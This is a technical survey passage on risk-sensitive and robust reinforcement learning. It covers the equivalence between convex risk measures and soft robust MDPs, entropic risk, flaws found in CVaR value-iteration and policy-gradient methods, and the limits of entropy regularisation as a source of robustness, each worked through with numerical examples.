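Norm balls are only one way to describe an adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove an equivalence for any convex risk measure ρ applied at each step, which includes nested CVaR and nested entropic risk. Their risk-sensitive agent solves Ruszczyński's equation, v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γρ(v(s′)) }. On the other side is what they call a soft robust MDP. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities P̂ at any step but has to pay a penalty D(P̂, P) for departing from the nominal P. The agent maximises, and the adversary minimises, the expected value of

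Σ γᵗ × [r(sₜ, aₜ) + γD(P̂ₜ, P)].

If D is the penalty in the dual representation of ρ, the two problems have the same values and the same optimal policies. An ordinary robust MDP is the case where D is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it. Osogami had proved versions for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. The new theorem covers discounted problems that run forever, and also holds for the value of any fixed policy, random or not.

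The proof uses induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, both values are zero. Suppose they agree when h steps remain, and call the common value v_h. With one more step to go, the agent could do no worse if it were allowed to see the adversary's first move before planning the rest, and no better if it had to follow the plan that is best for the last h steps. Both variants give the same result,

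max over a of min over P̂ of { r(s, a) + γ[D(P̂, P) + E under P̂ of v_h(s′)] },

so this must also be the value of the original game. The dual representation says that the minimum of the square bracket is ρ(v_h(s′)), which turns the game into the risk-sensitive equation. Each application of that equation shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so the values converge as the number of steps grows.

The penalty D doesn't depend on the policy, whereas the adversary's limits in Ruszczyński's measures do when the policy is random. For example, an agent might flip a coin to choose between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.68 at β = 0.1. The formulation of Zhang and colleagues gives the coin flip a value of 1.66, the average of 4 and −0.68. Ruszczyński's measure gives 1.39 because it applies entropic risk to the combined lottery.

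### The entropic case

For entropic risk, the penalty is KL(P̂, P)/β and the equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Σ P(s, a, s′) exp(−βv(s′)) }.

The adversary's best reply is the usual exponential tilt, now applied to the value of the next state, with P̂(s′) proportional to P(s, a, s′) exp(−βv(s′)).

Consider again the machine that earns 10 in each step it works and nothing while broken, and that switches condition with probability 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the equations are

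v(working) = 10 − 9 log[0.9 exp(−0.1 v(working)) + 0.1 exp(−0.1 v(broken))],

v(broken) = −9 log[0.1 exp(−0.1 v(working)) + 0.9 exp(−0.1 v(broken))].

Their solution is 33.5 for the working machine and 8.6 for the broken one, compared with 67.9 and 32.1 for a risk-neutral agent. The adversary raises the chance of failure from 10% to 57% and cuts the chance of repair to 0.9%. It pays a penalty of 6.75 in the working state and 0.73 in the broken one. Adding these up reproduces the first value:

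10 + 0.9 × (0.43 × 33.5 + 0.57 × 8.6 + 6.75) ≈ 33.5.

The agent would therefore give up even a working machine for a guaranteed 4 per step, which is worth 40.

Zhang and colleagues tested this objective on a ring of 14 states, where the states with the highest rewards lay close to the worst ones. With a 2% chance of missing the intended state, an agent with β = 0.1 chose the largest reward, while one with β = 1 chose a smaller, safer one. When the chance of a miss rose to 30%, the agent with β = 1 moved to the safest part of the ring. When the transition probabilities changed a lot, these policies did better than the risk-neutral policy and about as well as policies optimised directly for a KL uncertainty set. A larger β improved performance under large changes but tended to reduce it under small ones.

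### Learning the robust policy

The equivalence also helps with learning. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient of the robust value has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, except that the states come from the adversary's model. For a policy that stores a separate probability for each action in each state, following the exact gradient leads to a global optimum, provided the agent keeps visiting every state. Huang and colleagues had found earlier that following the gradient can fail to reach a global optimum for Ruszczyński's measures.

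The guarantee is weaker than for ordinary MDPs. If the agent spends as little as 1/M of its time in some state, the bound on the number of gradient steps grows with M⁴ instead of M². A more practical obstacle is that the agent collects its experience in the nominal model and can't easily sample from the adversary's. Derman and colleagues avoid this when only the rewards are uncertain, because the adversary then doesn't change the transitions. When the transitions are uncertain, their penalty contains the value function, so the penalty's gradient depends on the gradient they are trying to compute.

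For entropic risk, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a different method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The difficulty is the logarithm of an expectation, which a single recorded next state cannot estimate without bias. They learn the quantity inside the logarithm instead:

Z(s, a) = E[exp(−βv(s′))].

This is an ordinary average, so a neural network can learn it by regression. Each round proceeds as follows.

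1. For every recorded transition, compute v(s′) as the largest value over actions of r − (γ/β) log Z.
2. Fit a new Z to the targets exp(−βv(s′)).

The agent needs no model of the environment and no extra network for the adversary. The data must cover every state and action the agent might reach, including those it would reach only if the environment were moderately altered.

Learning becomes harder as caution increases. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error bound contains the factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β. At γ = 0.9 this is smallest at β = 0.1, where it is about 27. At β = 1 it is about 22,000. Since the number of samples required by the bound grows with the square of the factor, β = 1 requires about 650,000 times as much data as β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their method needs this much, but results in similar settings suggest that exponential growth is unavoidable. In their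 simulations with 100 states, training also became less stable as β increased.

### Discounting changes the risk coefficient

The theorem concerns nested risk. The static and nested forms of entropic risk agree, but only without discounting. The reason is a scaling rule that Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove in order to handle discounted returns:

entropic risk of γX with coefficient β = γ × (entropic risk of X with coefficient βγ).

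Each step therefore multiplies the coefficient by γ, so an agent that maximises the entropic risk of the discounted return has to use βγᵗ at step t and becomes less cautious over time. Its best policy can be deterministic and ignore past rewards, but it has to depend on the time step.

Suppose the agent chooses between the certain 4 and the gamble at every step, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It prefers the gamble once its coefficient is below about 0.0503. The coefficient is 0.0531 at step 6 and 0.0478 at step 7, so the agent takes the certain 4 at steps 0 to 6 and gambles from step 7 on. An agent with nested entropic risk keeps β at 0.1 and never gambles. If the first agent restarted its step count at 0 on reaching step 7, it would take the certain 4 for another seven steps instead of gambling as planned.

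Exponential utility still has a robust interpretation with discounting, although Zhang and colleagues call this unclear. By the dual representation for whole runs, the entropic risk of the discounted return is the value of a game in which the adversary incurs an undiscounted penalty of KL/β at every step. Tampering in the distant future incurs the same penalty as tampering now but does less damage, so the adversary tampers less and less. In the nested version, the penalty shrinks along with the rewards.

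Because the coefficient tends to zero, Hau and colleagues plan with the exact coefficients for the first T steps and then switch to the ordinary risk-neutral policy. The loss from doing so is at most

β × (range of rewards)² × γ²ᵀ / (8(1 − γ)²).

For rewards between −20 and 10, with β and γ as before, 50 steps are enough to bring this down to 0.03.

### Adding entropy or uncertain models

An entropy bonus fits into the same framework. Zhang and colleagues note that their equivalence for a given policy survives if the reward includes a regulariser. The agent's objective in each state is then the robust action values plus τ times the entropy, so the best policy is a softmax:

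Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E[exp(−βv(s′))],

v(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

Mai and Jaillet studied robust entropy-regularised MDPs in 2021. In these equations, β provides the protection against changed transitions, and τ makes the agent's choice random. At τ = 2, raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowers the agent's chance of taking the gamble from 82% to 9%.

The worst CVaR over an uncertainty set of models is also a convex risk measure, so the theorem covers an agent that applies it at every step. If the chance of losing is between 0.05 and 0.15, the gamble's worst CVaR at α = 0.2 is −12.5. The adversary picks 0.15 and then multiplies it by 5, which raises the chance of a loss to 0.75.

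Hau and colleagues replace the set of models with a probability distribution over models, and apply one risk measure to both the uncertainty about the model and the randomness within it. They also call this "soft-robust", although it involves no penalty on an adversary. They assume that the model is redrawn independently at each step. With entropic risk, uncertainty about the model then matters only through its effect on the average transition probabilities. If the chance of losing is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the agent can plan as if it were 0.1.

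That simplification depends heavily on drawing a new model at each step. Over two undiscounted plays at β = 0.1, the gamble is worth −1.35 if each play uses a new draw, but −4.93 if both use the same one, because a bad model then affects both plays. An agent that is unsure about a fixed feature of its environment faces the same draw at every step, a case Hau and colleagues leave to future work.

They also cover entropic value-at-risk. Its best policy is always the best policy for entropic risk at some β, so their algorithm solves the entropic-risk problem for a grid of β values and keeps the best result. They compared it with other methods on three standard problems, scoring each policy by its entropic value-at-risk at α = 0.01.

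| Method | River swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic value-at-risk over models and chance | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic risk with a constant coefficient | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| CVaR over models, mean over chance | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| Static CVaR over chance, average model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

The first method has an advantage because it optimises the score itself, though Hau and colleagues report that it also did better on CVaR and value-at-risk. In the population problem, the models differ widely but this has little effect on the return, so methods that focus on model uncertainty produce needlessly cautious policies. The constant coefficient also does badly there, because it makes the agent as wary of distant, heavily discounted losses as of immediate ones.

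## 2022 to 2026: faults found in CVaR algorithms

The policy gradient for static CVaR is computed only from the worst fraction α of episodes, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the agent's experience. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that the agent cannot learn from successful strategies if their returns never fall in that worst fraction, and that learning may then stop altogether. They call this problem "blindness to success".

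### Blindness to success

Their main example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, with step losses capped at 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment averaging 32. The average payment is therefore 6.4 per crossing, and the short route has the higher mean return. But the payments are exponentially distributed, so they average about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.05 should take the longer route.

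An agent trained with the gradient of Tamar and colleagues failed to learn this. It took the long route in up to half the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes, which all had a return of −32. The gradient weights each bad episode by how far its return falls below the value-at-risk. When all the bad episodes have a return of −32, the value-at-risk is also −32, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

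The agent is very unlikely to escape by chance. Suppose that a quarter of all episodes end with the same lowest return, that α = 0.05, and that each update uses 400 episodes. On average, 100 episodes in a batch will have that return, but the update can change the policy only if fewer than 20 do. Greenberg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the chance of this happening even once in a million updates is less than one in ten million, and larger batches reduce it further.

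Their remedy, CeSoR, separates the conditions the agent meets from the share of episodes it learns from:

1. The risk level starts at 1, so that the agent learns from all its episodes, and falls steadily to the target α over the first 80% of training.
2. A sampler makes difficult conditions more frequent, for example by raising the guard's payment, and the algorithm reweights the episodes to correct for this.

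If the sampler reproduced the worst fraction of episodes exactly, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its previous value, which would make up for the data that the standard method discards. In practice the reduction is smaller because the sampler can only approximate the worst fraction.

In the maze, the agent learned the long route only with both the sampler and the gradual change in risk level. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked the long route. With the gradual change alone, it found the long route but preferred the short one. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used a similar delay in EPOpt.

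Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds without colliding. The driver braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and the target was CVaR at α = 0.01. The standard CVaR method did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare accidents by keeping a greater distance. In a third task, the agent had to run enough servers to cope with rare surges in demand. The standard CVaR method kept eight servers running all the time, whereas CeSoR kept five and added more when a surge came.

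CeSoR needs a simulator or another way to control the training conditions, and someone has to decide which conditions the sampler may vary. It works only with policy gradients. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists low sample efficiency and blindness to success as limitations of the standard gradient. It notes that a 2024 alternative, which mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, works mainly when risk-neutral and risk-averse agents would act alike in most states.

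### A maximum and a minimum in the wrong order

In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed that value iteration over risk levels, which Chow and colleagues introduced in 2015, can fail however finely it divides the risk levels. The algorithm had seemed to avoid the traps described above because it came with a proof of global optimality, which many researchers accepted. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) still cited the proof as establishing convergence to a globally optimal policy.

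Their counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ it receives 10. In s₁ it can take a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, or decline and receive 0.

At α = 0.5, CVaR is the mean of the worst half of outcomes. If the agent gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, which has an overall probability of 0.2, and the reward of 10, which fills the remaining probability of 0.3. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If the agent declines, the worst half is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

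To see where the 4 comes from, let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to s₁. At α = 0.5 the adversary may double any probability, so ζ can range from 0 to 1. The decomposition sets the risk level in s₁ to αζ/0.5, which equals ζ. For a given ζ, a policy's value is ζ times its CVaR in s₁ at level ζ, plus (1 − ζ) × 10.

| ζ | Gamble | Decline | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
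| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each policy is the lowest value in its column, −14 for gambling and 0 for declining. The correct procedure finds the minimum for each policy and then chooses the policy with the higher one. The algorithm instead finds the better action for each ζ and then takes the minimum over ζ, which gives 4. In general,

max over π of min over ζ ≤ min over ζ of max over π,

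and Chow and colleagues had assumed that the two sides were equal.

Reversing the order lets the agent respond to the adversary's choice. Against an agent that always declines, the adversary would choose ζ = 1. In the algorithm's version, the agent would respond to that choice by gambling, for a mean of 40, so the adversary chooses 0.6 instead. A real agent never observes ζ, because the adversary is only a device for computing CVaR. A finer grid of risk levels cannot remove the error, because rounding does not cause it.

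The swap is sometimes harmless. In the earlier example with a first reward of 0 or 10, both orders give the correct value of 7. Even in the counterexample, the two actions tie at the level of 0.6, so the algorithm may still pick the right one. But Hau and colleagues also give a problem with three actions in which it picks the wrong one. The following rewards reproduce their result. State s₂ pays 200, and in s₁ the agent has three options:

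- a large gamble, which wins 600 with probability 0.75 and loses 600 otherwise
- a small gamble, which wins 300 or loses 100 with equal probability
- no gamble, which pays 0

At α = 0.5, the small gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50 for the whole problem, while the other two options have a CVaR of 0. The algorithm assigns level 0.5 to s₁, where the small gamble is worth −100 and the other two are worth 0. It therefore chooses one of those two and returns a value of 100, although the policy's true CVaR is 0. Larger rewards can make the loss from a wrong choice arbitrarily large, and the failure can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

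### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, by Godbout and Durand, traces the error to how the algorithm evaluates its policies. Each policy chooses an action based on the current state and risk level. When the adversary makes a state more likely, it also raises the risk level there, which can change the agent's action.

In the problem with three options, suppose the policy is not to gamble in s₁ at levels up to 0.5 and to take the large gamble at higher levels. An agent that starts with α = 0.5 arrives in s₁ at level 0.5, so it never gambles. The adversary would hurt this agent most by making s₁ certain, which would set the level there to 1. But at level 1 the policy is to take the large gamble, which has a mean of 300. The calculation therefore treats making s₁ certain as a bad choice for the adversary, although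 the agent would never take the gamble in practice.

Godbout and Durand express this as a set of constraints on the risk level. The levels must produce the adversary's worst case over whole runs, the changed probabilities must sum to 1 at every step, and the policy must choose the actions that the agent actually takes. If no assignment of levels satisfies all three constraints, the computed value is too high. It is never too low, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. A designer can check for this error by running the finished policy many times and computing the CVaR of its returns.

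If the policy does not depend on the risk level, its actions cannot conflict with the levels, so the value is correct. The method therefore works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when used to find the best one.

The algorithm was also supposed to find a single policy that would be optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand prove that such a policy need not exist, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find one. The same three options show why. The table gives each option's CVaR for the whole problem, followed by the risk level and the remaining threshold in s₁ when the agent follows the best option.

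| Starting α | Large gamble | Small gamble | No gamble | Level in s₁ | Threshold in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −200 | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 133 | 100 | 67 | 0.5 | 600 |

Each starting level has a different best option, but all three lead to level 0.5 in s₁. A policy that depends only on the state and the level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand therefore advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about.

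The last column shows that the difficulty comes from using the risk level as the agent's memory. Bäuerle and Ott's method tracks how much reward the agent still needs to reach its threshold, and this amount differs across the three cases. An agent that needs 0 minimises its expected shortfall by not gambling, one that needs 200 by taking the small gamble, and one that needs 600 by taking the large one. A single policy based on the threshold can therefore handle all three starting levels.

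### What the error touched and what survives

By 2023 many other researchers had built on the faulty equation. Hau and colleagues list a faster version of the algorithm by Stanko and Macek (2019), an extension to uncertain models by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), and work on the existence and computation of optimal policies by Ding and Feinberg (2022 and 2023). Chapman and colleagues used the equation in 2019 to analyse the safety of random systems, though they had hinted at the problem in their papers. Jin and colleagues applied the equation to motion planning for automated vehicles.

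These methods may still produce good policies, but their guarantee no longer holds. The grid experiment by Chow and colleagues is still a valid measurement, because the researchers counted collisions in simulation rather than relying on the computed values. However, it doesn't show that the routes were the best possible.

The adversarial interpretation of CVaR and the decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, from which Chow and colleagues started, both remain correct because they concern a fixed policy.

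Methods that track accumulated reward remain correct because they maximise over both the threshold and the policy, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. In the first counterexample, with a threshold of 10, the expected shortfall is 5 if the agent declines the gamble and 12 if it accepts. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then gives the true CVaRs, 10 − 5/0.5 = 0 for declining and 10 − 12/0.5 = −14 for accepting.

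Hau and colleagues prove that planning over risk levels does work for value-at-risk. Its formula maximises over the levels instead of minimising, so the order of this step and the maximisation over policies again makes no difference. Li, Zhong and Brandeau had published a similar method in 2022, but it contained a technical error that matters when several values qualify as the same quantile. For example, if a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Their stated objective was the lower end of this range, but their equations computed the upper end.

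Ni and Lai's (2022) decomposition of entropic value-at-risk fails even when the policy is fixed. For a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, at α = 0.75, the true value is about 0.14, but the decomposition gives 0.33, which is the CVaR. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for a fixed policy, but it fails in the same way as the CVaR decomposition when the agent optimises over policies. *RASR* solves the entropic-risk problem for a grid of coefficients, and its method remains valid because it does not use such a decomposition.

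### Tracking reward with a better learning signal

The equation of Bäuerle and Ott is correct but awkward for learning. The agent gets no reward until the end of a run, when it finds out how far it fell short of its threshold. If runs go on forever, an algorithm that starts with a value of zero everywhere stays at zero, because zero satisfies the equation. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by allowing only functions of a special form, a restriction that is hard to enforce in Q-learning or with a neural network.

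Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, remove the problem by giving the agent credit at every step for reducing its shortfall. If the agent still needs z and receives r, the credit is z⁺ − (z − r)⁺, where z⁺ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. An agent that needs 10 and receives 4 gets a credit of 4, and one that needs 3 and receives 10 gets a credit of 3. The new equation is

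u(s, z) = max over a of E[ z⁺ − (z − r)⁺ + γu(s′, (z − r)/γ) ].

Here u is z⁺ minus the smallest expected shortfall that Bäuerle and Ott compute, so the two equations have the same best policies. But u is bounded, and starting from any bounded guess, each application of the new equation shrinks the error by a factor of γ.

A computer still has to divide the thresholds into a grid. If the grid has spacing Δ, Muni and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's CVaR is within

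γΔ/((1 − γ)α)

of the best possible. Rounding the thresholds one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding them the other way gives an upper bound, so the user can see how large the remaining error might be.

The grid can become very large. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires about 36,000 thresholds per state. At γ = 0.99, it requires about 4 million. These numbers come from a worst-case bound, and coarser grids may work well. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 thresholds in their main test.

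Their Q-learning version fills this table without extra experience. Once the agent has seen a reward and a next state, it can calculate how any threshold would have changed, so it updates the entries for all thresholds after each step. The algorithm converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate. One run covers all risk levels, since changing α only changes the starting threshold.

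In the test, a robot crossed a small grid with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater. The robot switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route at an α between 0.5 and 0.6. Q-learning and the version with a known model agreed closely except around the switch. All the experiments used tables, so they don't show how well the method works with a deep network.

Muni and colleagues cite two related solutions. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) learn whole distributions of returns on an enlarged state, and Kim and Min (2026) use a method that handles only a limited number of steps. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also tracks accumulated reward, but when the agent must learn the rewards from people's judgements. It confirms that, for a given reward function, the agent gains nothing by randomising.

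### How much data a small α requires

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent also needs enough data to estimate rare outcomes. Wang and colleagues show why this becomes harder as α falls. If one action pays 1 with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.96, and both otherwise pay 0, their CVaRs at α = 0.05 are 0 and 0.2. To choose correctly, the agent has to detect a difference of one percentage point, which takes several thousand plays of each action. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two means would typically take about 50 plays of each.

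Their algorithm tracks the remaining threshold and rates rarely tried actions optimistically, so that it explores them. With total returns between 0 and 1, S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most SA/(α²ε²) episodes for its policies to fall short of the best CVaR by no more than ε on average. In the hardest cases, any algorithm needs at least SA/(αε²) episodes, and theirs matches this bound if the returns are spread smoothly enough. Reducing α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the lower bound by 20 and the upper bound by 400.

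Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider an agent that can simulate a transition from any state and action. They spread the criterion over the steps much as Muni and colleagues do. For T steps with costs between 0 and 1, their general bound is SAT⁴L²/ε² transitions, where L measures how sharply the criterion responds to changes in the total cost. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so the amount of data again grows with 1/α².

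The same approach covers an adversary with a KL budget for the whole run, and therefore entropic value-at-risk. It cannot cover budgets where the amount used to inflate a probability grows only in proportion to the inflation, because the adversary can then give a fixed share of the total probability to an outcome so rare that no realistic sample contains it. Chávez and Li show that this makes the problem statistically intractable.

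Nested CVaR is easier to plan with because it needs no memory, but its known sample-complexity bounds also grow with 1/α². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives a single bound for a family of nested criteria that includes CVaR and entropic risk. For CVaR, this bound is SA/((1 − γ)⁶α²ε²). The best bound specific to nested CVaR has (1 − γ)⁴ instead of (1 − γ)⁶, so it is 100 times smaller at γ = 0.9. For nested entropic risk, the bound grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ).

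## 2022 to 2026: where entropy regularisation does not give robustness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still lists robustness among the benefits of the entropy bonus, on the grounds that the agent keeps using several good actions instead of committing to one. Exact theorems support this when the rewards change. Eysenbach and Levine had proved only a lower bound for changes in the transition probabilities, and Ashlag and colleagues showed in 2025 that an entropy bonus cannot give an exact result for them.

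### The constant-reward test

Suppose a designer wants a penalty Ω that depends only on the policy π and the nominal dynamics P, as an entropy bonus does. Writing R(π, P) for the expected return, the penalty would have to satisfy

min over P̃ of R(π, P̃) = R(π, P) + Ω(π, P)

for every reward function. The adversary picks P̃ from a set that may itself depend on π and P. Now set every reward to 1. At γ = 0.9 every run has a return of 10, whatever the transition probabilities are, so both R terms equal 10 and Ω must be zero. (If runs can end early, setting every reward to 0 gives the same result.) The only penalty that works for all rewards is therefore no penalty at all.

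The same test shows that an entropy bonus does not even rank policies correctly by their worst case. When rewards are constant, every policy has the same worst case, but the bonus still ranks random policies above predictable ones. Penalties that depend on the value function can pass the test. For example, the penalty of Kumar and colleagues vanishes when rewards are constant, because every state then has the same value.

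This does not conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's result, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. When rewards are equal, the gap between the bound and the worst case is larger for some policies than for others. The exact theorems about changed rewards have no such gap, but they do not conflict with this either, because their adversary would not leave the rewards equal.

The impossibility concerns formulas that hold for all rewards. In a particular environment, an entropy-regularised policy may still be robust.

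### Many ways to take the same gamble

Ashlag and colleagues also prove that entropy regularisation can lower CVaR by any amount. Their definition of CVaR, as printed, is

min over η of { η + E[(return − η)⁺]/(1 − β) },

which is right for losses but averages the best outcomes when applied to returns. For the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, it gives 10 at β = 0.8, while the average of the worst fifth is −5. The proof, however, uses the dual representation for the worst outcomes, so the theorem holds for CVaR in the usual sense.

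In this construction, the agent chooses between a certain payment and a lottery whose mean is very slightly lower. An ordinary agent takes the payment. An entropy-regularised agent takes the lottery about half the time, because such a small difference in means has little effect on its choice. The lottery's possible loss can be arbitrarily large, provided a large enough win offsets it. The example is a somewhat unfair test of the entropy bonus, because the ordinary agent avoids the lottery only by luck and would take it every time if its mean were slightly higher than the payment.

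A different example avoids this. An agent can take a certain 4 or enter a room with 100 buttons. Every button runs the same lottery, which pays 3 + L or 3 − L with equal probability. An agent without entropy regularisation takes the 4, and would do so even if the lottery's mean were 3.9. At τ = 1 the room has a soft value of 3 + log 100 = 7.61, so the entropy-regularised agent enters it 97% of the time. Its mean reward is only about 1 lower than the other agent's, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3 − L instead of 4, which is −97 for L = 100 and −997 for L = 1,000. Even with only three buttons, it would enter the room more than half the time.

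The entropy bonus depends on the number of ways to act but not on how much the results vary. Applying entropic risk to the lottery as well removes the problem. At β = 0.1 and L = 100, each button is then worth about −90, and the entropy bonus from having a hundred of them is only 4.6.

### Entropy over states instead of actions

Policy entropy measures how random the agent is at each decision, while state entropy measures how widely it spreads its visits over the environment's S states. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the regularised objective adds τ times the entropy of d to the average reward per step.

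Ashlag and colleagues prove that this bonus also protects against an adversary who changes rewards. Let Δ(s) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the agent's average reward in state s. If the adversary must satisfy

τ log[ (1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/τ) ] ≤ ε,

then the worst average reward is

nominal reward + τ × (entropy of d − log S) − ε.

The proof is the same as for a KL penalty on actions, with states in place of actions. The adversary does the most harm by setting Δ(s) = τ log(S × d(s)) + ε, which lowers rewards most in the states the agent visits most. The paper's formula omits the S, so its adversary does not use its whole budget. Unlike the adversary that corresponds to policy entropy, this one can lower the rewards of all actions in a state together.

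For example, suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms at the start of a run and stays there for 100 steps. One room gives a reward of 2 per step and the other gives 1. With policy entropy at τ = 1, the entropy bonus for this single choice is at most log 2, compared with a total reward of 100 or 200, so the agent almost always picks the better room. With state entropy at τ = 1, it picks the better room in 73% of runs. If that room stops giving reward, the agent with state entropy still gets some reward in the other 27% of runs.

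The temperature also changes which errors the guarantee covers. As τ approaches zero, the adversary may lower the reward by up to ε in every state. As τ grows, only the average reduction over all states is limited, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few states.

For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues obtain a lower bound similar to Eysenbach and Levine's. If rewards are positive, the worst average reward is at least

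exp( E[log r] − τ × (log S − entropy of d) − ε ).

With a constant reward of 1, the true worst case is 1, but the bound reaches 1 only if the agent visits all states equally and ε = 0. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature lowers the bound without enlarging the set of dynamics it covers. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, so the drop may reflect the proof method more than the value of policy entropy.

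The bound's limit on the adversary depends on the ratio of the agent's visits to a state before the change to its visits after. If a wall blocks all access to a state the agent used to visit, this ratio is infinite, so the guarantee does not cover the wall.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

In experiments, however, state entropy gave its best results with walls. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty 8 × 8 grid from the MiniGrid task set, with a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. They compared no regularisation, policy entropy, and state entropy combined with some policy entropy. For each method they used the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the original grid by less than 5%. They trained with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

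| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six cells long in a random column | state entropy clearly best |
| Seven blocked cells scattered at random | both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more |
| Goal moved to a random cell | both helped, state entropy more, especially for distant goals |

They also used the Pusher task, in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, and blocked the direct path after training. With the same numbers of seeds and episodes, state entropy again gave a substantially higher success rate than policy entropy or no regularisation. The success rate rose with the temperature and then levelled off.

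The state-entropy agents also received a policy-entropy bonus, so either bonus could have caused the improvement. Training became unstable without policy entropy. But when the researchers trained an existing policy for another two million steps with state entropy alone, its policy entropy fell sharply and its success around the obstacle hardly changed. State entropy therefore seems to account for most of the benefit.

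These results look different from those of Eysenbach and Levine, whose policy-entropy agent often got a puck past a barrier. They compared it only with an ordinary agent that always used the same route, so their test could not show whether another kind of entropy would do better. They also found that robustness required a relatively large temperature, and the 5% rule limits the size of the coefficient. The choice of algorithm may matter too, since Ashlag and colleagues used A2C (another policy-gradient method) and PPO. The usual versions of both do not count future entropy in the value of a state, so the agent has less reason to seek out states with many good actions than it does under soft actor-critic.

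State entropy is harder to measure than policy entropy. In the example with two rooms, a single run visits only one room, so its entropy is zero even if the agent divides its runs evenly between the rooms. Ashlag and colleagues therefore estimate state entropy from several runs at once, and give the agent a bonus that grows with the distance from each visited state to its nearest neighbours in the sample. In Pusher, with only four runs per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance without the obstacle hardly changed, so a designer who tested only the original task would not have noticed the problem.

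One of their two explanations is that entropy is harder to estimate than return when there are many state variables. With n runs and D state variables, the error of the entropy estimate shrinks like n^(−1/D), while that of the return estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the entropy error takes four times as many runs when D = 2 but about a thousand times as many when D = 10. In Pusher, however, they measured the entropy of only the puck's two coordinates, so D = 2 and the two rates are the same.

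The other explanation concerns behaviour. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two separate routes of six cells each, or by a winding route of eight. If it uses the two short routes equally, the entropy of the cells it visits is log 12 (2.48) over many runs, but only log 6 (1.79) within each run. The winding route gives log 8 (2.08) in every run. An agent scored on single runs therefore learns to take the winding route every time, and a single wall can block it.

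*SEMDICE* (2025) maximises state entropy using experience collected by other policies. This could reduce the need for new runs, but the method is designed for exploration, not for robustness to changes in the environment.

### A state where every action fails

Entropy regularisation can also fail when nothing changes after training. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with continuous actions. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number to a doomed one. In the good state, the agent picks another number and earns 1 if that number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but loses 20 otherwise. In the doomed state, it loses 1 whatever it does.

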